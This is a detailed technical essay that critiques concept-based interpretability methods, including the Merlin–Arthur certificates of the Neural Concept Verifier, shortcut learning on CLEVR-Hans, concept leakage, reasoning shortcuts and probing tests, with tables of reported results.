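Turan and colleagues argue that κ should be small in concept space. They cite Wäldchen and colleagues' lemma that κ cannot exceed the largest number of features in any one input, and conclude that κ is at most the number of concepts Merlin selects. This would limit κ to 12 on CLEVR-Hans and 32 on photographs.

But the lemma counts every feature an input contains, whether or not Merlin sends it. In the Neural Concept Verifier, a feature is a complete selection of concepts with their values. There are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 of 64 entries and about 3.6 × 10⁹² ways to choose 32 of 10,000, so the lemma gives no useful limit on κ in either case.

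The pictures of fish and fruit from the previous section are a counterexample. Suppose the extractor detects each of the six fish and six fruits perfectly, and Merlin sends one concept per picture. Then κ is 6, because one picture contains all six fish, whereas the argument of Turan and colleagues implies that κ is at most 1. The value of κ depends on how many of Merlin's possible selections fit into one picture, and that number can be large even when he sends few concepts at a time.

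The number of possible selections also limits how much information a private code between Merlin and Arthur could carry. Choosing 32 of 10,000 concepts can convey about 307 bits, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10. Merlin could therefore easily signal the class through his choice, so the soundness test has to be rigorous.

The proof of the lemma gives an upper limit on κ that a developer could estimate from test data. For the selections that Merlin uses to convince Arthur, which are the only ones that matter to the bound, κ cannot exceed the average number of them that occur together in an input of the other class, among inputs that contain at least one. If the concepts are discrete, a developer could collect these selections and search the test scenes for them. The search would also find every selection that Morgana could have copied, and so give an estimate of α. However,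 the slots of the Neural Concept Binder have no fixed order. The same small sphere may be in slot 1 of one scene and slot 3 of another, and a search that compares entries position by position would miss the match.

### A theoretical lens

This kind of search does not work for photographs, because CLIP similarities are decimal numbers. Two images may both be close to "rodeo", but they will almost never have exactly the same similarity to it, let alone to 32 phrases at once, so selections recur no more often than patches of a photograph do. Turan and colleagues acknowledge this and say the bound is easiest to evaluate for discrete encodings of moderate size.

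Exact values also make the concept names less informative than they look. A person who reads "boots" among the selected features assumes that boots mattered. But Arthur receives a number for each feature, and 32 such numbers may together indicate the class even if the names have little to do with it. Morgana can send only values that the image has, so she may not be able to expose this. A simple control would be to give Arthur 32 randomly chosen similarities and measure how accurate he can become.

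According to the paper's main text, the predictions "provably rely on sparse subsets of high-level concepts". By design, Arthur sees only the selected concepts, but Merlin reads all 10,000 before choosing, so changing an unselected concept can still alter the selection and, through it, the decision.

In the appendix, Turan and colleagues are more cautious, calling the theory a "theoretical lens" rather than a quantitative certification of each data set. They add that treating one class at a time does not directly cover Arthur's final choice among all the classes.

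They also state that the guarantee is not causal. Merlin selected "rodeo" for about 30 of 32 test images of cowboy hats. Even a perfect bound would not establish that Arthur would recognise a cowboy hat on a shop shelf, or reject a picture of a rodeo where nobody is wearing one.

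## Can a certificate detect a shortcut that works throughout the training data?

A certificate computed only from data in which a shortcut never fails cannot detect that shortcut. In the CLEVR-Hans3 training scenes of Stammer and colleagues, every class 1 scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey. Imagine two versions of Arthur, the verifier, who both receive full descriptions of the selected objects:

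- One names class 1 whenever he receives a large cube and a large cylinder.
- The other does so only if the cube is grey, and otherwise abstains.

No training scene outside class 1 contains both objects, and no class 1 scene pairs the cylinder with a large cube of another colour. The two Arthurs therefore give the same answer to everything Merlin or Morgana can send. They have the same completeness, soundness, κ and α, so the Merlin–Arthur theorem guarantees the same information for both. Neither more scenes from the same source nor a stronger Morgana would help tell them apart.

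This limits what anyone can infer from the data, but someone with access to the trained model can still experiment on it. One scene with a large red cube and a large cylinder is enough to tell the two Arthurs apart. The experimenter needs a way to produce that scene and a reason to suspect that the model relies on colour.

A person may also notice the shortcut among Merlin's selected features, though it is easy to miss. Turan and colleagues present one explanation as recovering the CLEVR-Hans class rule, "small cube and small metal sphere". But in CLEVR-Hans3 the rule requires the cube to be metal, and the metal sphere is the shortcut. This may only be a slip of wording, but a reader who did not already know the rule would have no reason to question it.

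### The Neural Concept Verifier on data with shortcuts

Turan and colleagues trained the Neural Concept Verifier, their concept-selecting version of the game, on CLEVR-Hans data with different shares of clean images (those without the shortcut). They compared it with linear and nonlinear bottleneck models that use the same concept extractor. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent, and the gap is validation minus test accuracy.

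| Clean data | Model | Hans3 validation | Hans3 test | Hans3 gap | Hans7 validation | Hans7 test | Hans7 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Linear | 95.65 | 90.54 | 5.11 | 90.37 | 85.27 | 5.10 |
| 0% | Nonlinear | 98.70 | 95.04 | 3.66 | 98.09 | 90.69 | 7.40 |
| 0% | Neural Concept Verifier | 99.44 | 94.21 | 5.23 | 98.38 | 92.23 | 6.15 |
| 1% | Linear | 96.28 | 91.03 | 5.25 | 90.74 | 85.41 | 5.33 |
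| 1% | Nonlinear | 99.10 | 94.84 | 4.26 | 98.17 | 92.65 | 5.52 |
| 1% | Neural Concept Verifier | 99.37 | 97.11 | 2.26 | 98.19 | 94.68 | 3.51 |
| 5% | Linear | 95.38 | 93.34 | 2.04 | 90.37 | 86.37 | 4.00 |
| 5% | Nonlinear | 98.41 | 96.13 | 2.28 | 98.32 | 95.19 | 3.13 |
| 5% | Neural Concept Verifier | 99.59 | 98.88 | 0.71 | 98.47 | 96.24 | 2.23 |
| 20% | Linear | 95.67 | 93.46 | 2.21 | 89.93 | 87.21 | 2.72 |
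| 20% | Nonlinear | 99.15 | 98.09 | 1.06 | 98.21 | 97.00 | 1.21 |
| 20% | Neural Concept Verifier | 99.37 | 98.82 | 0.55 | 98.63 | 97.74 | 0.89 |

With no clean data, the Neural Concept Verifier scored 0.8 points below the nonlinear model on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images and had the largest gap of the three. The 0.8-point difference is smaller than the standard deviations between runs (1.4 and 1.0 points), so the game may have made little difference there. The Neural Concept Verifier led on CLEVR-Hans7 by 1.5 points, but the paper's text says it had the highest test accuracy in every setting.

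Turan and colleagues do not report soundness for these runs. If Morgana never succeeded, as in the runs without shortcuts, and every class had the same error rate, the validation result would guarantee 0.87 of the 0.92 bits of information about a class, and the test result only 0.60 bits. The validation completeness of 99.44% is slightly higher than the 99.20% that the system reached when neither training nor validation contained shortcuts. A developer with only the validation images would therefore have issued a better certificate for the classifier trained with shortcuts than for the one trained without them, even though the first classifier is worse.

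A few clean images changed the result considerably. With 1% clean data, which the paper counts as 105 images, the Neural Concept Verifier's test error on CLEVR-Hans3 fell by half, from 5.8% to 2.9%, while the nonlinear model's stayed at about 5%. With 5%, the Neural Concept Verifier reached 98.88%, practically the same as the 98.92% it achieved after training without shortcuts. The nonlinear model needed 20% clean data to get back to its own shortcut-free level. (Test accuracy is a better guide here than the gap, because the researchers added clean images to the validation sets too.)

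Turan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the interaction between provers and verifier, but the comparison does not separate that interaction from the effect of extra training. The nonlinear model appears to be the same network as Arthur before the provers join, because their scores on the data without shortcuts are identical. The Neural Concept Verifier then trains for up to 50 more passes through the data, including clean images. Turan and colleagues do not report a control run with the same extra training but no Morgana, which would settle whether the adversary is responsible.

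### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. If the developer selects models only by held-out accuracy, an arbitrary factor, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, determines which model results. They found signs of this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

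A shortcut can also arise because it carries information that the intended features lack. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had put around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, in which case the most accurate classifier for that data has to use the ink. A developer who removes this dependence should then expect lower accuracy on held-out data. In CLEVR-Hans3, by contrast, the intended rule is perfectly accurate on the training data, which lacks scenes where the rule and the shortcut give different answers.

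A structural conflict should damage every training run in much the same way, while underspecification makes runs differ once the data changes. The 2026 results of Turan and colleagues fit the second pattern. With no clean data on CLEVR-Hans3, the standard deviation of the Neural Concept Verifier's accuracy across runs was 0.15 points in validation and 1.41 on the test images. For the nonlinear model, the figures were 0.32 and 0.96. When the training data contained no shortcuts, the test figures for the two models were only 0.32 and 0.37. Runs with similar validation accuracy presumably depended on the shortcuts to different degrees.

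However, agreement between runs does not show that a model avoids the shortcut. The linear model had a gap of 5.11 points with a standard deviation of 0.09 on both sets of images. The training problem for a linear classifier has essentially one best solution, so every run produces the same dependence on the shortcut.

### Informative or misrepresented

Wäldchen and colleagues extend their guarantee to data that differs from the world. Write D for the distribution the data comes from and T for the true one. For a feature z and a class l, they define the bias as

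d_z = | P_D(class l | z ⊆ x) − P_T(class l | z ⊆ x) |.

With two classes, it does not matter which one l is. They prove that, for any threshold δ, Merlin's feature has a precision of at least

1 − δ − d_z

in the world, with at least the probability that Markov's inequality gives for a precision of 1 − δ in the data, such as 70% for δ = 0.2 and an average precision of 0.94.

Their example is water in photographs of boats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the pictures containing water in a dataset show a boat, but only 30% of such pictures in the world do. The bias of "water" is then 0.6, and with δ = 0.2 the lemma guarantees a precision of only 0.2 in the world. A selected feature is therefore either informative in the world or misrepresented in the data.

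The proof adds little more than the triangle inequality to the earlier theorem, and nobody can calculate d_z without knowing the true distribution. The result is more useful for diagnosing bias. If Merlin keeps sending features that show water, a developer knows which part of the dataset to examine.

This diagnosis does not apply to the grey cubes. A large grey cube together with a large cylinder still has a precision of 1 in the test scenes, so its bias is zero and the lemma correctly implies that it is informative. However, an Arthur who relies on it misses most of class 1 in those scenes.

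A second lemma covers such losses by adding a penalty to both error rates. The penalty is based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The lemma measures this distance between each class in the data and the same class in the world, and uses the larger of the two distances. If all eight CLEVR colours are equally likely in the test images, seven in eight class 1 scenes contain a large cube in a colour that large cubes never have in that class's training images, so the distance is at least 0.875. The bound on the completeness error is then more than 87%, although the measured error was below 6% on average. The bound is useless when the shortcut is perfect, because the penalty is largest in that case.

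### Data from several environments

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, look to the source of the data for extra information. Their example is a beer review with a positive rating for smell. The passage about smell explains the rating. The overall verdict also predicts the rating, because smell influences the verdict. The passage about palate predicts it too, because the two senses are related.

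In the paper's numerical example, each of the three passages is either positive or negative and predicts the smell rating correctly 90% of the time, so mutual information does not distinguish them. The example also includes a second environment, a batch of data in which 60% of the smell passages are positive instead of 50%. The reviews are otherwise generated in the same way.

| Passage | Correct in environment 1 (%) | Correct in environment 2 when positive (%) | Correct in environment 2 when negative (%) |
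|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Overall verdict | 90 | 92.6 | 86.7 |
| Palate | 90 | 91.2 | 88.3 |

Only the smell passage predicts the rating equally well in both. The method therefore looks for the selected features Z that carry the most information about the label Y, under the condition that the environment E adds nothing further:

H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z).

To enforce this, the researchers train a selector with two predictors. Both see the selected text, and one of them also learns which environment it came from. The selector minimises

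L_without + λ h(L_without − L_with),

where L_without and L_with are the losses of the predictors without and with the environment, and h is an increasing function. If knowing the environment improves predictions, the selector pays a penalty and has to find other text.

This condition can detect the grey-cube shortcut. Suppose that half of the class 1 cubes in a second batch of CLEVR-Hans3 scenes have other colours. Among scenes that don't contain both a large grey cube and a large cylinder, the share belonging to class 1 then rises from zero to 20%, and a predictor that receives the batch as an input can use this difference. Precision doesn't detect the change because it is calculated only on scenes that contain the feature.

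The method needs the shortcut to vary between environments while the relation between the intended concept and the label stays fixed. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) states this assumption for its own use of the method. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes a classifier that associated cows with green pastures and failed on cows on sandy beaches. Photographs from ten farms would not have helped if all ten had green pastures. The relation between the concept and the label can also vary. If two hospitals diagnose borderline lesions differently, a real disease sign predicts the label differently in each, and the method penalises using that sign.

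Small differences between environments also take a lot of data to detect. In the beer example, a conventional statistical test with 80% power would need nearly 2,000 reviews with a positive verdict from each environment to detect the difference for the verdict, and nearly 9,000 with a positive palate passage to detect it for the palate. Chang and colleagues prove that selecting the true cause minimises the loss in the worst possible test environment, but the proof assumes their causal model, sufficient data and training that finds the best solution.

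### Stress tests and clean examples

A developer without several environments can test the model on inputs chosen to separate the shortcut from the intended concept. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test:

- **Stratified tests** compare accuracy between subgroups of the existing data. They fail when the shortcut is perfect, because the subgroup that matters, class 1 scenes with a cube of another colour, is empty.
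- **Shifted tests** measure accuracy on data from a different distribution, such as the CLEVR-Hans test images. The new data has to break the shortcut, which is easiest to arrange if somebody already knows what it is.
- **Contrastive tests** compare the model's answers before and after a change to the same input, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a source tag onto a car. The developer has to know what to change and be able to change it alone.

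Clean images can be used to reveal a shortcut or to help remove it, but not both. If Turan and colleagues had kept their 105 clean images for testing, the Neural Concept Verifier trained without them would have failed on about six, compared with the fewer than one expected from its validation error. They instead added the images to the training data, which halved the error, but they needed other clean images to measure that improvement.

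Someone also has to identify which images don't contain the shortcut. That was easy for CLEVR-Hans because its creators added the shortcuts themselves. For the PASCAL horses, someone would have had to set aside photographs without a source tag years before anyone had noticed the tags.

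## Do the concept units detect what their names say?

Concept units often don't detect the concepts they are named after, even in models that classify accurately. A bottleneck model's "large cube" unit may respond to a different property altogether, or its score may carry information about the label beyond the named concept (concept leakage). Either can help the model predict the class, even though people read a high score to mean that the image contains a large cube.

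### Fours, fives and parity

Most concept extractors produce soft scores, numbers between 0 and 1 that express confidence. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how much extra information these scores can carry. They predicted whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using MNIST images with no fours or fives. Both concepts were therefore absent from every image, so a classifier that knew only their true values would be right half the time.

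The researchers first trained the extractor without labels for which digits were odd. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict parity from its two scores. The second network reached 69% accuracy. The scores depend on how far an image lies from the extractor's decision boundary, so images with the same true concept values get different scores. The scores roughly preserved the order of the images along the direction in which the images vary most, and position along that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

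Earlier in 2021, Margeloiu and others reported leakage in models whose extractor and classifier were trained together. They suggested training the extractor without class labels, but the digit experiment shows that this is not enough to prevent leakage.

Leakage can also hide the fact that a concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three random numbers x, y and z and defined the label as whether at least two of them are positive. Their model had units for only "x is positive" and "y is positive". The true values of these two concepts determine the label when they agree, but when they differ, the label depends on z. The best possible AUC (the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) using only those true values is therefore 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so the scores from its two units must have carried information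 about z. Someone judging the model by its AUC could wrongly conclude that the two concepts were enough to predict the label.

Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not consistently learn that concept. Removing correlations between units did not work either, because uncorrelated units can still depend on each other.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing a unit's score with the concept's true value. Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the learned score, y for the label, I for mutual information and H for entropy. The concepts-task leakage of the unit is

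CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) ).

Suppose an image belongs to a class if at least one of two concepts is present, and each is present independently in half of the images. The label then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true value of one concept provides 0.31 bits of information about it. If the learned score for that concept fully determines the label, the leakage is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 ≈ 0.62. A similar measure compares how much pairs of concepts reveal about each other.

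A more direct test is an intervention, in which a person replaces the predicted scores with the true concept values. Accuracy should not fall unless the classifier relied on other information in the scores. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on rendered 3D shapes, both with perfect concept and class accuracy. Given the true concept values, one model kept its perfect class accuracy, while the other's fell by about 67 percentage points. The models differed only in how much weight training gave to predicting the concepts correctly.

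Across eight data settings, the correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. CTL's lowest correlation came from photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data in the study. CTL also evaluates each unit separately. Two scores could each be uninformative about the label on their own and still determine it together, so a CTL of zero does not prove that nothing leaks. Parisini and colleagues point out that a successful intervention does not prove it either.

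### The cost of preventing leakage

The most reliable remedy is to use hard concepts. The extractor outputs only 0 or 1 for each concept, and the classifier trains separately on the true concept values, so it can't learn to exploit anything else. How much accuracy this loses depends on whether the concepts are sufficient for the task. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, the accuracy attainable from the true values of the rest fell from 100% to 83.6% on bird species and from 99.9% to 84.0% on skin lesions. Leakage can spare soft models part of this loss, and an incomplete set of concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model tested.

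Hard concepts can still be wrong. A "large cube" unit that responds to large grey things also outputs 0 or 1.

Other remedies reduce leakage without eliminating it:

- **More weight on concept accuracy.** Leakage falls as this weight rises, but only to a minimum that depends on the type of model. Beyond a certain point, the model may fail to learn the classification task.
- **A suitable classifier.** When a task required a nonlinear rule, giving the model a linear last step increased leakage in seven of nine kinds of model. The linear weights are easy to read, but part of the rule has moved into the scores. This supports the decision of Turan and colleagues to make Arthur nonlinear.
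- **Richer concept representations.** Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a number, which improves accuracy but makes leakage worse. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment on birds in which such a model was about as accurate after losing up to 90% of its annotated concepts.

Concept embedding models can also respond well to interventions even when they leak, partly because they are trained with interventions. The intervention test is therefore unreliable for them.

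Researchers disagree about whether all leakage is harmful. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the label can be useful if it is well controlled, while information about other concepts never is. Parisini and colleagues are warier of extra information about the label. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for tumour grade also carries hidden information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes that information too.

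The quality of the corrections matters too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested interventions on a synthetic robot-classification task. With one set of concepts, perfect corrections to all uncertain concepts raised a bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. Expert corrections raised it only to 86.0%, and corrections from a language model lowered it to 83.6%.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can also attach the wrong meaning to its concepts and still get every label right. This is called a reasoning shortcut. Under the earlier rule, an image belongs to class one if it contains exactly one of an orange square and a blue circle. If the extractor marks each shape as present when it is absent and absent when it is present, every concept value is wrong, but "exactly one" still holds for the same images, so the labels are all correct.

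An extractor that looks at the whole image at once can go wrong in more ways. An image can contain neither shape, only the square, only the circle or both, and the extractor may report any of the four in each case. Each combination shares its label with one other, so 2⁴ = 16 extractors label every image correctly, and 15 of them have the wrong concepts. If the extractor has to judge each shape separately, the double flip is the only wrong extractor that still labels every image correctly. Labelling the square in the training images would rule that out too, because the class label then determines whether the circle is present.

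*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from driving. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the "red light" unit responds to both, the car still stops whenever it should, but its explanation is wrong when it stops for a pedestrian. The mistake becomes dangerous under a different rule, such as one that lets an emergency vehicle pass a red light if no pedestrian is on the road. The system registers the pedestrian as a red light, finds no pedestrian and drives on.

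### When do the labels determine the concepts?

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study the harder case in which the model learns both the concepts and the rule (the "inference layer") that turns them into a label. The learned concepts have no names at first, so they can be reordered or negated and still count as correct, provided that the inference layer undoes the change. By this standard, the double flip is a shortcut only when the rule and the names are fixed in advance.

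Write α for the map from true concepts to learned concepts and β for the map from learned concepts to labels. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model has the intended concepts and the intended rule, up to such renaming, under five conditions:

1. The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
2. The true concepts determine the label.
3. No unintended pair of deterministic maps (α, β) gives the right label for every combination of concepts in the training data.
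4. The inference layer gains nothing from hedging. If two sets of concept values lead to different labels, mixing them never makes any label more probable than the better of the two would.
5. Training reaches the highest possible likelihood.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. In one of their tasks, a model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts when the model is given the rule and about 100,000 when it has to learn the rule.

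Predicting the sum is much safer than predicting its parity. If the same extractor reads both digits and the rule is addition, two images of the digit d must produce 2d, so the extractor has to read each as d. Parity provides no such check, because any digit added to itself gives an even number.

The fifth condition refers to the whole data distribution, but developers have only a finite sample. Marconato and colleagues review results for finite samples. One rules out a general bound on the risk of reasoning shortcuts. The double flip is consistent with this, because it makes no label errors however many labelled images there are. Others show that the concepts can be learned from limited data if the extractor factorises into separate parts, or if the inference layer is unambiguous enough, which is true of addition but not of parity.

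### Experiments with reasoning shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues tested these predictions with models that received class labels but no concept labels. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a score of 1 is perfect. The model with a given rule is DeepProbLog, which applies logic rules to the concepts. The other is a bottleneck model.

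| Task | Rule | Labels | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum of two digits | Learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | Given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Parity of the sum | Learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Rendered scenes | Given | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Rendered scenes | Learned | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The models learned the right concepts for the sum task, where theory rules out shortcuts, but not for the other two tasks. Giving DeepProbLog the correct rule did not prevent these failures. The models often merged several true concepts into one, which suggests that training tends to produce the simplest concepts that fit the labels.

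The shortcuts also caused errors on new combinations of digits. In another test, the two digits in each training pair were both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A model can fit these pairs by reading only the parity of each digit and subtracting the second parity from the first, which fails when an even digit comes before an odd one. A bottleneck model scored 0.99 on the familiar combinations and 0.01 on the missing one. Teaching it the correct rule on true concepts left the score on the missing combination at 0.01. Full concept labels raised that score to 0.40, and both together raised it to 0.97.

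Bortolotti and colleagues tried three remedies on the parity task that work without concept labels: making the model reconstruct the image from its concepts, spreading its predictions across more concept values, and contrastive learning, which makes altered versions of an image yield similar concepts. None made the concepts or the rule more accurate, even in combination, though contrastive learning did stop concepts from merging. Adding concept labels improved every measure. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Marconato and colleagues still describe effective mitigation without heavy annotation costs as an open problem.

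Even perfect concept labels do not guarantee that the model learns the right rule. If two concepts always occur together, the inference layer can use either, so a bottleneck model with accurately named concept units can still depend on grey cubes.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

Expert concept labels are expensive, so many developers get concept labels from a vision-language model instead, a network trained on images and text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with the original annotations of three data sets.

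The quality of the labels varied widely between datasets. When Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in words, labelled photographs of birds, 97% of the concepts it reported were present, and it reported 90% of the concepts that were present. On celebrity faces, the figures were 56% and 54%. On rendered coloured shapes, even CLIP, the best of the three labelling models overall, reached only about 30% on both measures. Debole and colleagues suspect that the shapes looked too unlike the images these models had been trained on.

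They then trained bottleneck models on the different labels, with the same list of concepts for each. To measure leakage, they predicted the class separately from the learned concept scores and from the true concept values, starting with the concepts least related to the class. The measure is at most 1, and it is 0 if the learned scores never predict the class better than the true values do.

| Data set | Source of concept labels | Class F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage |
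|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Original annotations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Coloured shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Coloured shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces | Original annotations | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Original annotations | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
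| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

When the task was to predict a person's recorded gender from their face, both models with automatic labels classified slightly better than the one with human labels, although their concepts were much worse. A developer who looked only at class F1 would have chosen a model with automatic labels.

The AUC figures need some caution. Random scores give 0.5 under the usual definition, so an average of 0.25 would mean that units tend to rank images in the wrong order. But a separate measure of how cleanly each unit tracks a single true concept was also lower with CLIP than with the original annotations (0.19 versus 0.75 on birds).

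Vision-language models have improved since these experiments and may well produce better labels now. Better labels would not necessarily prevent leakage, since the model trained on human labels for faces also leaked.

The length of the concept list may matter too. The automatically labelled models did worse on birds than in their original papers, which had used up to 10,000 generated concepts. Debole and colleagues suggest that a long list preserves information about the class even if the individual concepts mean little. The Neural Concept Verifier of Turan and colleagues also uses 10,000 phrases for photographs, so its accuracy there is weak evidence that the concepts match the phrases that name them.

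### Tying a concept to a place in the image

One way to check a unit is to see which part of the image its concept corresponds to. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with a generative model. An encoder turns a medical image into a code from which a generator can rebuild it, and the bottleneck model predicts the concepts from that code. To locate a concept, the system:

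1. shifts the code in the direction that strengthens or weakens the concept, by several different amounts;
2. generates an image from each shifted code and compares it with the unshifted reconstruction;
3. marks roughly the 5% of pixels that change most each time, and keeps those marked in at least five comparisons.

Small shifts may produce no visible change, while large ones may also alter features that tend to accompany the concept. Using shifts of several sizes is meant to isolate the pixels that belong to the concept itself.

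The concepts were about as accurate as those of the best competing models, with an average F1 of 63% on skin lesions and 39% on chest X-rays. But 39% is low for units that are supposed to detect abnormalities, and locating a concept precisely does not make its detection reliable. The chest X-ray task also counts an image as abnormal if any of 14 abnormalities is present, so a model could confuse two abnormalities and still get the final label right, as with the pedestrian and the red light.

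Fang and colleagues judge the locations from example images, where their method's locations look narrower and more specific than those of other methods. They report no numerical score for location, although the skin data includes human markings they could have used to calculate one.

A marked region, like a heatmap, cannot show whether a unit responds to a cube's shape or its colour, but the generated images can help. If strengthening "large cube" turned a red cube grey, a person could see that the unit had learned the wrong property.

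### Testing the label of a neuron

Other researchers start with a trained network and try to describe what each neuron detects. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, also test whether the description is right. They collect the images that activate a neuron most, crop them to the relevant region and group similar crops. CLIP then proposes concepts for each group, and an image generator produces new pictures of each concept. They test each concept by its activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

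For one neuron, the method produced two candidate descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of small round beards activated the neuron 26% of the time, compared with 98% for pictures of curly dense coats, so the test rejected "small round beards".

On a ResNet-50 image classifier, the new method's average activation rate was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method. This comparison favours the new method, which discards descriptions that score below the initial average and then recalculates the average. Without this verification step, the new method scored 72.87%, which is a fairer figure to compare and still a clear improvement. On a network trained on satellite images, which look unlike the generator's pictures, the full method reached 75.45%.

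A high activation rate shows that pictures of the concept usually activate the neuron, but not that the neuron ignores everything else. A neuron labelled "curly dense coat" could also respond to a shaggy carpet, and the test includes no pictures of carpets unless somebody adds them. If the generator usually draws large cubes in grey, a neuron that detects large grey cubes will pass as a detector of large cubes.

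### Guarantees relative to the extractor

The Merlin–Arthur bound does not depend on the concepts' names. Swapping the names "cube" and "sphere" throughout the Neural Concept Verifier would not change the completeness error, the soundness error, κ, α or the guaranteed information. The guarantee therefore concerns the values a particular extractor produces. A claim about real cubes and spheres also requires evidence that the extractor detects them.

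For discrete concepts, a developer can obtain this evidence by comparing the selected entries with human labels. If each selected entry is wrong in at most 1% of scenes, all 12 entries that Merlin sends are right in at least 88% of scenes. With 32 entries, they would all be right in at least 68%. The developer has to measure errors on the entries Merlin selects, because an average error of 1% across all 64 entries would allow 0.64 errors per scene, and all of them could be among the 12 that Arthur receives.

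The test images also have to include large cubes of other colours, or a unit that responds only to large grey cubes will seem to make no errors.

This calculation does not apply to the similarity scores used for photographs. A person can judge whether a picture shows a rodeo, but the picture's similarity to the word "rodeo" has no correct value. Converting the scores to yes-or-no values would let people check them and would limit leakage, but it would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

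## Can tests on a finished network show that it uses a concept?

Tests on a finished network can provide good evidence that its decisions depend on a concept, but each of the main tests can give a false positive or miss a real dependence. These tests work on ordinary networks, without a concept bottleneck or a prover. The tester needs only images whose concepts are known and access to the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

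### Probes

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network needs every concept that a probe can read from its activations. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a control version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

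In one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time for a network trained on the control data and 82.9% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. When the probe had to tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, it was right 78.8% and 79.5% of the time, respectively.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these with random vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell by about 20 points but stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate artificial task, two strings matched if they began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

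The networks in these experiments are old, but the problem persists. In the 2026 skin-cancer audit by Rane and colleagues, a probe assigned importance to a lens artefact that was absent from the network's training data.

A successful probe shows only that a layer contains information correlated with the concept. A failed probe can be more informative, as Ravichander and colleagues point out, because later layers cannot use information that is absent. But this holds only if the probe is at least as good as those layers at extracting the concept.

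### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors goes a step further and measures whether the output responds to the concept. Rane and colleagues credit the method to Kim and others in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction in which this classifier's score for "stripes" rises fastest.
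3. For each image x of the class of interest, such as zebras, compute the directional derivative

   S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

   where a(x) is the image's activations and h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of them. It measures how fast the score rises when the activations move slightly in the direction v.
4. Report the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

A concept with no consistent effect has a score of about 0.5. Any direction can produce a high or low score by chance, so the tester repeats the procedure with many sets of random images and uses a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. Vectors trained to separate two sets of random images provide a further baseline.

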